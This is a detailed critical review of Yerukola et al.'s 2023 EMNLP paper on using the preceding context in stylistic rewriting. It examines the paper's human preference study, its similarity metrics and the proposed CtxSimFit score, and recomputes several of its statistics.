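# "Don't Take This Out of Context!": Yerukola et al. (2023) on Context in Stylistic Rewriting

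## Stylistic rewriting and the case for context

Stylistic rewriting means changing the style of a text while keeping what its author meant, such as making a casual message formal or turning an insult into a civil objection. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, also call it text style transfer and have worked on it for more than a decade. For most of that time, they had systems rewrite one sentence at a time in a target style, and scored each rewrite by comparing it with the original sentence.

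In *Don't Take This Out of Context!*, Akhila Yerukola, Xuhui Zhou, Elizabeth Clark and Maarten Sap argued that stylistic rewriting systems and the methods used to score them both need the text that comes before the sentence being rewritten, but leave it out. They wrote the paper at Carnegie Mellon University, Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, and published it in December 2023 in the proceedings of EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing.

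The paper covers three kinds of rewriting, which differ in how much of the original they must preserve. Formality transfer is the strictest, since it must preserve both content and intention and may change only the manner of expression. Detoxification, which makes offensive text less offensive, may also change the content as long as the author's intent still comes through. Sentiment transfer makes a positive sentence negative, a negative one positive, or a neutral one either, so it changes both content and intention by design. It must keep the subject, so a complaint about a mechanic becomes praise of the same mechanic. This fits badly with the general definition, because little of a complaining reviewer's intended meaning remains once the complaint becomes a compliment.

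Yerukola and colleagues used seven datasets of between 900 and 1,500 examples each. The formality data came from Reddit threads, news articles and blogs, the sentiment data from everyday dialogues and Yelp reviews, and the detoxification data from three collections of conversations. Throughout, "context" means only the one turn before the reply to be rewritten in a conversation, or the three sentences before the text to be rewritten in a document.

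### How researchers score a rewrite

Researchers usually evaluate rewrites on style strength, meaning preservation and fluency. They can score style strength and fluency without the original sentence. For style strength, they use a classifier, a model trained to recognise a style such as formal English, and take the probability it assigns to the target style. For fluency, they compute a language model's perplexity on the rewrite, which is low when the model gives each successive word a high probability.

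Ideally, a meaning preservation score would reflect whether a reader takes the same message from the original sentence and its rewrite. In practice, researchers measure how similar the two sentences are and use that as a proxy.

Some of these similarity scores, such as ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, works in much the same way, and METEOR also counts matching word stems and synonyms. Semantic scores instead use a language model to convert text into lists of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings, such as "buy" and "purchase", get similar numbers. SBERT produces one list for each sentence and compares the two lists. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with its nearest counterpart in the other and averages the similarity of the pairs.

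A semantic score therefore penalizes a change of vocabulary less than a word-based score does, but both compare only the original sentence and the rewrite. As Yerukola and colleagues noted, the field had not settled on which kind to use, and most studies that asked people to judge rewrites did not show them the preceding text either.

### Why one sentence may not be enough

The paper's argument starts from a claim by the philosopher John Searle and the psychologist Herbert Clark that what a speaker means by a sentence depends largely on its context. Some sentences can hardly be understood without it. In one of the paper's Reddit examples, a commenter calls a film the best Bond movie ever and its theme song the worst. Someone asks whether the commenter has seen *Spectre*, and adds "For the latter, not the former." When GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, rewrote this reply in an informal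 style without access to the comment, it wrongly turned the last part into "Not you, but someone else."

With the comment available, the same model correctly connected "latter" and "former" to the song and the film. But it changed the reply's meaning by calling *Spectre* "definitely one of the best Bond movies", praise that was pointedly absent from the reply.

One way a model that receives only the sentence can handle the missing information is to play safe and swap words for synonyms. In the paper's opening example, a system has to make an informal reply in a conversation formal. The non-contextual rewrite, from a model shown only the reply, uses the word "inundated". This is formal enough and not wrong, but it is generic, because one can be inundated with emails, visitors or water. The contextual rewrite, from a model also shown the previous turn, uses "workload" and "overwhelming", which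 make the trouble clear. The loss in such cases is modest, but readers who could see the conversation generally preferred contextual rewrites.

A model rewriting without context can also commit to one reading of a message and lose its main point. In an example from the paper's dialogue data, one speaker asks, "Shall I see you on Friday morning?" and the other answers, "That's not good for me at all. It'll have to be another time." The task is to make the answer positive. Given only the answer, GPT-3.5 wrote, "That's great for me. Let's plan for another time." As a reply to the question, this accepts the Friday meeting and then postpones it. Given the question too, the model wrote, "Friday morning doesn't work for me, but let's plan for another time," which keeps the refusal and improves the tone.

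The first rewrite looks fine on its own. "That's great for me. Let's plan for another time" would be a sensible answer if the other speaker had offered to postpone. The contradiction appears only when the rewrite is read with the question, so a judge who never sees the question has no reason to object.

It is easy to check what a word count makes of this pair. Treat each contraction as one word, and the refusal has thirteen words. The rewrite that accepts the meeting has nine, five of which also occur in the refusal ("that's", "for", "me", "another", "time"). The rewrite that keeps the refusal has twelve and shares four. The simplest version of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the combined length of the two texts:

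- accepts, then postpones: 2 × 5 / (13 + 9) ≈ 0.45
- declines politely: 2 × 4 / (13 + 12) = 0.32

The incoherent answer scores higher because it is closer to the original wording, even though it drops the "not" that was essential to the message. A semantic score might do better on this pair, but it would still be computed without the question.

Sentiment transfer is arguably supposed to change the meaning, so a rewrite that accepts the meeting did what the task demanded. The paper's own definition allows the intention to change, so the rewrite can be faulted only for being incoherent as a reply. The example is good evidence that fit with the conversation matters, but weaker evidence about meaning preservation, because the task never specified how much of the original meaning to keep.

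If a rewrite is judged to keep the original's meaning by how similar it is to the original, an exact copy gets the best score. Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022), in *APPDIA*, had already found this problem with offensive Reddit comments. They trained two general-purpose language models, BART and T5, on inoffensive rewrites by expert sociolinguists. Compared with the original comments, BART's output scored 76.2 out of 100 on BLEU and T5's scored 74.8, while the experts' own rewrites scored about 60. The models seemed to preserve the content better than the experts, but only because they changed too little. An automatic classifier judged just 44.7% of BART's rewrites and 51.3% of T5's to be inoffensive, against 68% of the experts'.

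This finding supports the complaint about metrics, but not yet the complaint about context. A similarity score penalizes a rewrite for every departure from the original, even when the sentence stands alone. Context helps with the narrower problem of telling justified departures from invented ones. Without seeing the previous turn, a reader can't tell whether the model took an added word from it or made the word up.

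Yerukola and colleagues also argued that people who want help with a message or a paragraph already have the surrounding text, so a test that hides it doesn't reflect actual use well. Google's Chrome browser now has a rewriting function that accepts optional context along with the text (Chrome for Developers, 2025), although the documentation's sample code uses that field for an instruction about tone rather than a preceding passage.

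### Earlier attempts to supply context

Yerukola and her co-authors were not the first to give a rewriting system more than one sentence. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Text Style Transfer*, built a model with two encoders, components that convert text into numbers. One encoder processes the sentence and the other processes up to 50 words of the surrounding paragraph, including text that comes after the sentence. A further layer merges the two results, and a decoder produces the new sentence from the merger. To train the model, they minimised a sum of five penalties:

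L = L(rewrite) + λ₁L(coherence) + λ₂L(reconstruction) + λ₃L(back-translation) + λ₄L(style)

The first penalty is for departing from a human-written rewrite. The coherence penalty comes from a separate classifier, which Cheng and colleagues had trained to tell intact paragraphs from those with a random sentence swapped in. This penalty grows when the new sentence seems out of place. The other three let the model learn from sentences that have no human rewrite. Two penalise the model for failing to reproduce a sentence, either directly or after converting the sentence to the other style and back, and the last penalises it for missing the target style. The λs set the relative weights.

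A model that rewrites sentences in context needs examples that include the surrounding paragraph. None existed, so Cheng and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite 14,734 sentences from emails at the energy company Enron to change their formality, and 23,158 sentences from Reddit to change their offensiveness.

The paper's cleanest test of context compares a plain model with one that adds only the second encoder. On formality, the coherence classifier rated 78.1% of the plain model's sentences as coherent, compared with 81.3% for the model with the second encoder. Style accuracy barely changed, and overlap with the human rewrites fell slightly. The full model did better on all of these measures, but part of its advantage in coherence is unsurprising because its training included a penalty from the same classifier. The human comparison is more persuasive. Crowd workers who could see the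 paragraph found the full model's formal rewrites more consistent with it in 51.5% of cases, against 19.7% for a strong sentence-only model. However, the two systems differed in more than context, so the second encoder doesn't account for the whole gap.

Atwell and colleagues gave their rewriting model, DialoGPT, much less context. They collected about 2,000 offensive comments that Reddit moderators had removed, along with the post or comment each one answered. Software then labelled the discourse relation between the two, meaning how one text relates to the other, for example by explaining or contrasting with it. DialoGPT received this label in front of the comment, but not the text that the comment answered. Further labels marked relations within the comment itself.

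The single label alone raised BLEU against the original from 45.3 to 47.9, and all the labels together raised it to 49.6, while the share of inoffensive output rose from 66.3% to 67.7%. One of the experts compared 100 pairs of rewrites and preferred the one with labels in 40 cases and the one without in 29. With one judge and a margin of eleven, this result is suggestive at most. It also doesn't separate the effect of the earlier post from that of relations inside the comment.

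In *Conversation Style Transfer using Few-Shot Learning*, Roy, Shu and colleagues (2023) moved from single replies to whole stretches of customer-service dialogue. They conveyed the target style through a few example dialogues instead of naming it. A large language model first rewrote a conversation in a neutral form, following a separate set of worked examples, and then rewrote that version to match the style of the example dialogues. The styles included those of a terse chatbot and the chatty human agents of the restaurant chain Chipotle.

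Professional annotators ranked the rewrites, and the rankings were converted to scores between 0 and 1. With GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the score for appropriateness to the conversation rose from 0.81 when utterances were rewritten one at a time to 0.99 when the model was given two turns of context. Most of this gain came from one direction of rewriting, from chatbot to Chipotle agent, where the score rose from 0.48 to 1.00. Bloom, a much larger model, improved less, from 0.95 to 0.97.

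Adding context also had drawbacks, which its proponents tend to overlook. Style strength with GPT-NeoX fell from 0.89 to 0.81 with two turns of context, and to 0.70 with four or five. Given the longer context, Bloom sometimes invented new utterances or swapped the agent's words with the customer's. Roy and colleagues also used rewrites as training data for a program that sorts customers' requests by purpose. Nobody would read these rewrites as part of a conversation, and rewriting sentence by sentence worked better. They suspected that this was because it produced a stronger style.

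Yerukola and colleagues studied the question with large general-purpose models and styles that have ordinary names. They prompted GPT-3.5 with two worked examples and GPT-NeoX with ten, and did not train a rewriting system of their own. The examples included the preceding text for contextual rewrites but not for non-contextual ones. As a control, they also produced random-context rewrites by showing the model a context from another example. If any additional text improved the output, these rewrites should improve too.

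The larger departure was in evaluation. Yerukola's team checked whether the standard automatic scores agree with the preferences of human judges who have read the context, which earlier work had not done. Showing judges the surrounding text was unusual but not new, since both Cheng's and Roy's teams had done it. Roy's team had relied entirely on people to judge appropriateness because an automatic measure was hard to come by. Yerukola's team proposed their own measure, CtxSimFit, which combines similarity to the original with fit to the preceding text.

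## What human judges preferred

Yerukola and colleagues had two models rewrite sentences with and without the preceding text. They then showed paid workers pairs of these rewrites, along with the preceding text, and asked which rewrite was better in five respects. The workers tended to choose the contextual rewrites when the task was to change formality or remove toxicity, but had no clear preference when it was to change sentiment.

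### Making the rewrites

The seven datasets contain 7,400 examples in total. For the formality data, the team took formal replies from Reddit forums such as r/askscience and r/Economics, and informal ones from forums about films, fantasy football and relationships. The formal documents were CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the informal ones were blogs. Classifiers scored the style of each sentence, and the team chose a sample that ranged from mild to strong.

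GPT-NeoX and the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3.5 rewrote these sentences. The team wrote the worked examples in their prompts by hand, and several move details from the context into the rewrite. In one, a person complains about small stuff stuck under a keyboard and asks for the best way to clean "it". The sample rewrite asks how to remove the debris obstructing the keyboard. In another, the sentence mentions only "the general", and the sample rewrite calls him General John Allen, a name from the preceding sentence.

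Examples like these encourage a model to add material from the context, not just use the context to understand the sentence. A more restrained prompt might have led to fewer additions, but the team did not try one.

In the human study, workers compared only contextual and non-contextual rewrites, not random-context ones. They may sometimes have preferred the contextual rewrite just because it was longer and more detailed, since it is the longer one in six of the paper's nine main examples. Including random-context rewrites would not have ruled this out, because details from an unrelated conversation are easy to reject. A non-contextual rewrite of the same length would have been a better check.

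### The comparison

The workers judged 290 pairs. Half of the 100 formality pairs came from Reddit and half from documents. The 100 sentiment pairs all came from everyday dialogues, and the 90 detoxification pairs were split equally among the three collections of conversations. Only 50 pairs, all of them about formality, had a document as context.

The team picked sentences with the strongest style, such as the 50 most formal and the 50 most informal. For detoxification, they picked replies that three classifiers all scored as highly toxic. These sentences need the most rewriting, so the results may not carry over to a slightly too casual email, which is probably closer to what people bring to a writing tool.

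Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged each pair for 27 cents apiece. They saw the context, the original sentence, the target style and the two rewrites, and answered five questions:

- **Naturalness:** which rewrite would they choose if they had said the original sentence?
- **Style strength:** which is closer to the target style, whatever has happened to the meaning?
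- **Event-level similarity:** which better keeps the people, things and relations in the original, leaving the context aside?
- **Intended meaning:** which better conveys the original's overall message, including its tone and what it implies?
- **Overall fit:** which suits the preceding context better?

Workers could also answer that either rewrite would do, and the majority answer among the three workers decided each question. As worded on the form, the naturalness question is about general preference. Workers also had to imagine themselves as the author when answering it, because nobody consulted the people who wrote the sentences.

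The paper does not identify which model wrote the rewrites that the workers judged. This is a serious omission because the two models sometimes used context very differently. In one detoxification example, someone answers a badly spelled boast with "It's so amusing when the illiterate try to taunt." Both models were given the boast as context. GPT-3.5 wrote a civil but new message, "I'm not sure I understand what you're trying to say. Could you please rephrase?" GPT-NeoX kept the remark about amusement and replaced "illiterate" with a longer phrase about being uneducated, which left the message recognisable but still rude. A preference for contextual rewrites would mean different things depending on which kind the workers mostly saw.

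How the team recruited workers may also have biased the result. Candidates first judged three pairs of rewrites that the team had written, choosing which rewrite in each pair had the stronger style and which was more natural given the context. To pass, they had to match the team's answers on all three style questions and at least two of the three naturalness questions. This presumably kept out careless workers, but it also kept out anyone who disagreed with the team more than once about naturalness in context, which is close to what the study set out to measure.

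The instructions for the formality task also favoured contextual rewrites. In two of the three worked examples, the rewrite marked as better suited to the context borrowed a detail from it. One of these rewrites, the sentence about General John Allen, also appears in GPT-3.5's prompt, as does the better-suited rewrite from the third example. The team therefore used the same sentences to show the model what to write and the workers what to prefer. It is hard to tell how many votes this changed, if any.

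A larger gap in the design is that every worker saw the context. The study measured what people prefer after reading the conversation, but not whether reading it changes their preferences. Testing that would have required a second group to judge the same pairs without the context. The paper's criticism of earlier human evaluations, that judges who lack context reward the wrong rewrites, is based on examples such as the Friday meeting, not on a measured difference between two groups of judges.

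The team also tried only one length of context for each kind of text, though they suspected that more context would improve the rewrites. Roy and colleagues had found that style weakened as they added turns, so the best length may well depend on what the user cares about most.

### The votes

For detoxification, contextual rewrites won about 50% of the pairs on naturalness and fit, and non-contextual rewrites won about 20%. For formality, the figures were about 50% and 30%. For sentiment, they were about 35% and 30%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither rewrite won in the remaining pairs.

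Judges also rated contextual rewrites higher on intended meaning, and generally on style strength, but event-level similarity did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks.

The team called a result significant if p was below 0.1, meaning that a gap at least as large would turn up less than one time in ten if workers had no real preference. The usual threshold is 0.05. In the abstract, the team wrote that people "significantly prefer" contextual rewrites, without mentioning the looser threshold or the exception for sentiment.

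The paper reports only whether p fell above or below 0.1, so the following values are reconstructed from its rounded percentages. For formality, those percentages give about 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties in 100 comparisons. The paper's test splits ties evenly, which makes the count 60 to 40. A fair coin tossed 100 times produces a split at least that uneven about 5.7% of the time, so p is about 0.057. This is below the paper's threshold of 0.1 but slightly above the usual 0.05.

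Splitting the ties is cautious, though, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Dropping them leaves 50 wins out of 80 for formality and a p of about 0.03, so that result doesn't depend entirely on the lenient threshold. With ties split, p is below 0.01 for detoxification and above 0.6 for sentiment. The evidence for detoxification is therefore much stronger than the evidence for formality, even though the paper reports both as p < 0.1.

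Five questions on three tasks make fifteen tests. At a threshold of 0.1, we would expect one or two to look significant by chance. The paper reports more wins than that, but they are not independent, since a worker who likes a rewrite will probably favour it on several questions.

The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.43 according to the authors. A plain average of their fifteen separate figures is slightly lower, at 0.40, and the figures vary a good deal:

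| Krippendorff's alpha | Formality | Detoxification | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Style strength | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Event-level similarity | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Intended meaning | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overall fit | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Random disagreement can't by itself produce a lead of 50% to 20%, because it pushes the two shares closer together. But it does make the judgment on any single pair unreliable. The study's best-supported finding is that contextual rewrites fit the conversation better in detoxification, where the lead was widest and the workers agreed most. Workers also judged these rewrites more natural by about as wide a margin, but they agreed much less about it.

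### Recovering a message or replacing it

Some of the paper's examples show why workers would choose the contextual rewrite. In one exchange, a person asks whether Rolando really called just to tell them to shut up. Rolando replies, with an expletive, that he did, and tells them to shut up again. Without the question, GPT-3.5 rewrote "I did!!" as a boast, "I am very proud of my accomplishment! yeah". With the question, it wrote, "Yes, I was asking you to be quiet." This second rewrite is very good detoxification because it keeps the message and removes the abuse.

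The reply about *Spectre* is a more awkward case because GPT-3.5 added praise for the film. Yerukola and colleagues cited this example both for resolving what the words referred to and for adding extra details, and it did both. The competing rewrite, "Not you, but someone else", was nonsense, so a worker could reasonably have chosen GPT-3.5's version despite the unwanted compliment. A win in a head-to-head comparison shows only that a rewrite was preferred to the alternative.

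In another detoxification example, someone is asked what they would do in a zombie apocalypse and answers, again with an expletive, that they would kill themselves. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer without being given the question, it produced "I am feeling overwhelmed and hopeless, so I'll die", which makes a flippant remark look like a cry for help. When given the question, it wrote, "I'd rather not think about a zombie apocalypse."

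Yerukola et al. argued that the speaker really meant that they wanted to avoid the apocalypse, and that the contextual rewrite captured this. The rewrite does reflect that the remark was not a confession of despair, which only the context could have revealed. But it doesn't answer the question, which the original did, however darkly. Something like "I wouldn't want to live through that" would have been inoffensive and closer to what the speaker said.

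In the hardest case, a person complains that their throat feels weird and dry, and someone replies with a crude joke about the downsides of oral sex. GPT-3.5's non-contextual rewrite, "there are negative aspects to performing oral sex", keeps the content but sounds clinical. Its contextual rewrite is "I hope you feel better soon."

That is a kind and fitting reply to someone with a sore throat, but it is hard to call it a rewrite of the joke. Detoxification can change the content but should keep the intent, which here was to tease. "Oof. That'll teach you" would have kept the teasing. The model's reply might have been written without seeing the original, so it wouldn't help a person who wanted their own message reworded.

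Yerukola and colleagues listed this example among the contextual rewrites that include extra details. They argued that such details are acceptable if they suit the context, because workers still preferred contextual rewrites for naturalness and fit. This argument is persuasive when the context supplies the detail, such as a name in place of "the general". It is less persuasive for the sore throat, where the rewrite lost the joke, and for *Spectre*, where the model added an opinion. A high fit score can't justify either change, because fit measures how well a rewrite suits the text before it, and a completely different reply can suit that text perfectly.

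The question about intended meaning should detect such substitutions, and contextual rewrites won on that question too. This is the best evidence that workers weren't simply rewarding pleasant replies. But the paper does not report votes on individual pairs, so readers can't tell whether workers thought "I hope you feel better soon" kept the joke's meaning or merely preferred it on the other questions.

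### The problem with sentiment

The weak result for sentiment led Yerukola et al. to suggest that the task itself might be ill-defined, since the feeling a system has to reverse is often what the writer meant to convey, especially in a review.

In pilot tests with Yelp reviews, workers struggled to choose rewrites that changed the sentiment and kept the meaning, partly because even sentences that a classifier had labelled neutral seemed positive within a positive review. The team therefore left the reviews out of the human study. In one review, a customer praises a mechanic called Tim for a quick, cheap repair and then calls him friendly and funny. Asked for a negative version without the context, GPT-NeoX wrote, "He is also a very rude, unamused guy who makes you feel anxious." The "also" makes no sense after a paragraph of praise. With the context, the model began the sentence with "However"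 and made the criticism milder. This improves the flow of the paragraph but still adds a criticism that the customer didn't make.

The dialogues that remained in the study have the same difficulty. In one, a speaker proposes buying fruit, and the other objects that it is heavy and awkward to carry to the top. In GPT-3.5's positive rewrite without context, the second speaker says the fruit is light and very convenient to carry. In the rewrite with context, the speaker calls buying fruit a great idea and looks forward to a snack on the way up. Both rewrites drop the objection, as the task more or less requires, and there is no obvious standard for deciding which is more faithful.

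Yerukola et al. said that the sentiment task confused workers, citing lower agreement among them and their trouble reaching a consensus on whether the meaning survived. The figures support only part of this. Agreement on intended meaning was practically the same for sentiment as for the other two tasks, at 0.43. It was lower on events and lowest on style strength, which here meant how positive a rewrite was, at 0.19. One possible reason is that a polite refusal and a cheerful acceptance are positive in different ways, and the form did not specify which kind to prefer.

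Another way to deal with the conflict is to stop treating closeness to the original as a goal. In *SENSESHIFT* (2026), a later study of sentiment rewriting, eight volunteers compared pairs of sentences on how well they fit a document and how closely they matched a target on a scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers reported similarity to the original only as a diagnostic and left it out of the overall score. This makes judging easier, but the overall score no longer reflects whether the result is the same message in a different style.

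## How well automatic metrics match the judges

Yerukola and colleagues also scored the rewrites automatically. The usual similarity metrics gave higher scores to the non-contextual rewrites, although the judges preferred the contextual ones. For GPT-3.5, the average SBERT similarity to the original sentence was 0.70 for non-contextual rewrites and 0.59 for contextual ones. The ROUGE scores were 0.28 and 0.18, and the BERTScore values were 0.92 and 0.90. The order was the same for GPT-NeoX, and on all seven datasets.

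Length probably explains much of this, because added words lower a similarity score even when they fit the conversation. Word error rate, another of the paper's metrics, is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the rewrite, divided by the length of the original. It can exceed 1 only if the rewrite is longer than the original. GPT-3.5's contextual rewrites averaged 1.66, against 0.88 for its non-contextual ones, so either many of the contextual rewrites were longer than the original or a few were much longer.

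GPT-NeoX's rewrites averaged 0.57 on SBERT when the model was given the real context and 0.54 when it was given a random one. On BERTScore, both averaged 0.90. A metric that compares only the original and the rewrite scores relevant and irrelevant additions almost the same.

The automatic metrics conflict with the judges only on similarity. GPT-3.5's contextual rewrites had a higher average score from a style classifier than its non-contextual ones (0.74 against 0.70), and lower perplexity.

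### Agreement pair by pair

The team used Spearman's correlation to test whether each metric picks the same winner as the judges in individual pairs, which averages can't show. The method converts two sets of values to ranks, with tied values sharing the average of the ranks they occupy, and measures how closely the ranks agree. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

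The team coded each human judgment as 1 if the contextual rewrite won, 0 for a tie and −1 if the non-contextual rewrite won. They coded a metric as 1 if it scored the contextual rewrite higher and −1 if it scored the non-contextual one higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.3.

The lexical metrics, which compare words, had an average correlation of 0.09 with the judgments of overall fit, and the semantic metrics averaged 0.23. Both kinds tended to favour the non-contextual rewrite whatever the judges thought, which makes them nearly useless as a guide to fit. They did not reverse the judges' choices pair by pair, as their average scores might suggest, because that would have produced a strongly negative correlation.

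### Adding the context to existing metrics

The simpler of the team's two remedies keeps the existing metrics but adds the context to their input. An ordinary similarity metric computes sim(S, X), where S is the original sentence and X is the rewrite. The context-infused version puts the context C before the original and computes sim(C + S, X), so a rewrite also gets credit for material it shares with the context.

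This raised the average correlation with overall fit to 0.60 for lexical metrics and 0.56 for semantic ones. The average scores changed less uniformly:

| GPT-3.5 averages | Sentence only: contextual | Sentence only: non-contextual | With context: contextual | With context: non-contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| METEOR | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
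| SBERT | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

SBERT shows the clearest reversal, entirely because the score for non-contextual rewrites falls by 0.21, since they contain little from the context. ROUGE still slightly favours the non-contextual rewrites. In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that nearly all the context-infused metrics favoured contextual rewrites. For GPT-NeoX, the averages in that version support this for only three of the eight metrics: SBERT, Smatch (which compares graphs of the sentences' meaning), and perplexity given the context.

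The Friday meeting shows what the change can and can't do. Without the question, the answer that accepted and then postponed scored higher on simple ROUGE than the polite refusal. Adding the question lengthens the comparison text from 13 words to 20. The refusal gains two matches, "Friday" and "morning", while the other answer gains none:

- accepts, then postpones: 2 × 5 / (20 + 9) ≈ 0.34
- declines politely: 2 × 6 / (20 + 12) ≈ 0.38

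The better answer now scores higher, but only because it repeats two words from the question. An invented answer, "Friday morning is great for me. Let's plan for another time", makes the same mistake as the bad one and scores 2 × 6 / (20 + 11) ≈ 0.39, higher than either. Context-infused word overlap increases when a rewrite mentions the context, even if the rewrite gets the context wrong.

### CtxSimFit

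The team's other remedy scores similarity to the original and fit with the context separately, then averages them:

CtxSimFit = α · BERTScore(S, X) + (1 − α) · NSP(C, X)

NSP stands for next sentence prediction, one of the tasks that researchers at Google used to train the language model BERT. The model received two passages and predicted whether the second followed the first in the source text (*BERT*, 2018). The second passage was the actual continuation half the time and a random sentence from elsewhere in the training text otherwise. CtxSimFit combines BERT's probability that the rewrite follows the context with BERTScore, whose share of the result is the weight α, 0.5 by default.

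GPT-3.5's averages give:

| Rewrite | BERTScore | NSP | CtxSimFit at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Non-contextual | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.905 |
| Random-context | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.845 |

The contextual rewrite scores 0.02 lower than the non-contextual one on BERTScore but 0.06 higher on NSP. With a weight of α on BERTScore and 1 − α on NSP, its overall lead is 0.06(1 − α) − 0.02α, or 0.06 − 0.08α. The lead reaches zero at α = 0.75, and above that weight the non-contextual rewrite scores higher.

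With GPT-NeoX, contextual rewrites lose their lead on CtxSimFit even at the default weight. They averaged 0.90 on BERTScore and about 0.93 on NSP, while non-contextual rewrites averaged 0.93 and 0.90, so both kinds score about 0.915. Their CtxSimFit averages match to two decimal places on four of the seven datasets, but for GPT-3.5 they match only on the Yelp reviews.

Random-context rewrites came last for both models on every dataset. This is reassuring, but the test is easy for NSP because BERT learned the task by spotting sentences taken from other text, and these rewrites contain such material.

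CtxSimFit's correlations with human judgments of overall fit were 0.93 for formality, 0.85 for detoxification and 0.78 for sentiment, an average of 0.85. That average is far higher than for the context-infused metrics, and Yerukola and colleagues presented the metric as much closer to human preferences than the sentence-level scores.

### Are the correlations too good?

These figures are close to the highest that the coding allows. The judgments take three values and the metric only two, so if the judges call any ties, a metric can't reach 1 even if it picks their winner in every other pair. Its score then depends on which option it picks in the tied pairs.

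With the approximate percentages for formality (50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties), a metric that gets every decided pair right has a correlation of about 0.94 if it gives every tie to the non-contextual rewrite, and about 0.89 if it splits the ties evenly. The same calculation, which the paper does not include, can be done for the other tasks:

| | Reported for CtxSimFit | All decided pairs right, ties split evenly | Highest possible |
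|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Detoxification | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

So CtxSimFit would have had to match the judges' choice almost every time, and to favour the non-contextual rewrite in most of the tied formality pairs. That would be surprising for a formula that combines two rough scores, especially as the workers themselves often disagreed about fit in the formality task. The percentages are approximate, and fewer ties would raise the limits, but someone should still recompute the figures from the individual votes.

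The team's comparison of different weights raises a similar doubt. At α = 0.1, where NSP makes up nine-tenths of the score, the correlation is about zero. At α = 0.2, it is between 0.54 and 0.66, depending on the task. The paper does not explain the jump or report a correlation for NSP alone.

The formula should give similar results at these two weights. Suppose the non-contextual rewrite leads by 0.02 on BERTScore, the average for GPT-3.5. At α = 0.1, the contextual rewrite wins if it leads on NSP by more than 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.9 ≈ 0.002. At α = 0.2, it needs a lead of more than 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.8 = 0.005. Only pairs between these thresholds change winner. For the correlation to rise so sharply, many pairs would have to fall within this narrow range, and the large majority of the changes would have to match the judges' preferences. This could happen if BERT often gave the two rewrites almost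 identical probabilities, but then the winner of many pairs would depend on differences of a few thousandths.

The paper also reports two different sets of correlations for the default weight, α = 0.5. The comparison of weights gives 0.88, 0.82 and 0.73, while the appendix gives 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. The first set is close to the appendix's values for Kendall's correlation, a related measure based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. Kendall's values tend to be a little lower on data like these, so the most likely explanation is that the team used a different measure in the two places. That would be harmless, but readers shouldn't compare the two sets of figures directly.

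The team tested the weights on the same 290 pairs that produced the main correlations and did not confirm the result on a separate set of judgments. Equal weights are a natural default, so they may not have tuned them much. The choice of formula is a bigger concern because of when it appeared.

Yerukola and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 24 May 2023 and the final one on 23 October. The first version already included the context-infused metrics and the human study, with the same numbers of pairs and the same approximate win rates. It did not include CtxSimFit or any correlations with the judges, and its argument rested on average scores alone. The team therefore seems to have introduced CtxSimFit after seeing the judges' votes. Designing a metric to fix a known failure is legitimate, but its success on those votes is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

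### Blind spots in the formula

A system can still score well on CtxSimFit by changing too little, a problem Atwell and colleagues found with similarity scores. An unchanged sentence has a BERTScore of 1, and its NSP score should also be high, because the original did follow the context and BERT was trained to recognise sentences that do. At α = 0.5, this copy beats the 0.925 average for GPT-3.5's contextual rewrites if its NSP score is above 0.85, so an insult left intact could easily score well.

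The CtxSimFit formula has no term for style, so anyone using it has to measure style separately, as the team did with classifiers. A high score is informative only when the rewrite has also reached the target style. Anyone who wants a single ranking of systems must still decide how much loss of similarity or fit to accept for a gain in style.

The formula is also weak at detecting a rewrite that replaces the message. Its two halves are weighted equally, but BERTScore has less influence because it varies much less than NSP. Across both models, all seven datasets and all three kinds of rewrite, average BERTScore ranges only from 0.86 to 0.95, while average NSP ranges from 0.69 to 0.98. GPT-3.5's random-context rewrites scored just 0.01 lower on BERTScore than its contextual ones. A reply such as "I hope you feel better soon" would probably lose little on BERTScore for dropping the original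 joke, and could make up the loss on NSP because it suits the complaint about a sore throat.

NSP may measure topic more than coherence. *BERT* reports that the model got 97% to 98% of its next-sentence questions right, but a random sentence is usually about something else, so a model can do well just by detecting a change of topic. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this criticism in *ALBERT* and tested it by giving a model trained on NSP two consecutive passages, either in the right order or swapped, so that topic could not reveal the answer. The model was right 52.0% of the time, barely better than guessing.

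Judging the Friday meeting answers requires this distinction, because both are about arranging a time but one contradicts itself. Training a model to spot random sentences gives it little practice at detecting such contradictions. BERT was also trained on books and Wikipedia, whereas 240 of the 290 judged pairs were replies in conversations.

*FFCI* (2020), a framework for evaluating summaries, had already used NSP to score coherence, applying it to each pair of neighbouring sentences and averaging the results. Its rationale was that NSP could assess the flow of the writing without being limited by the sentences' factual content. This independence from content is a drawback for rewriting, because a rewrite can flow well from the previous comment even if it adds praise for *Spectre* that the speaker never gave.

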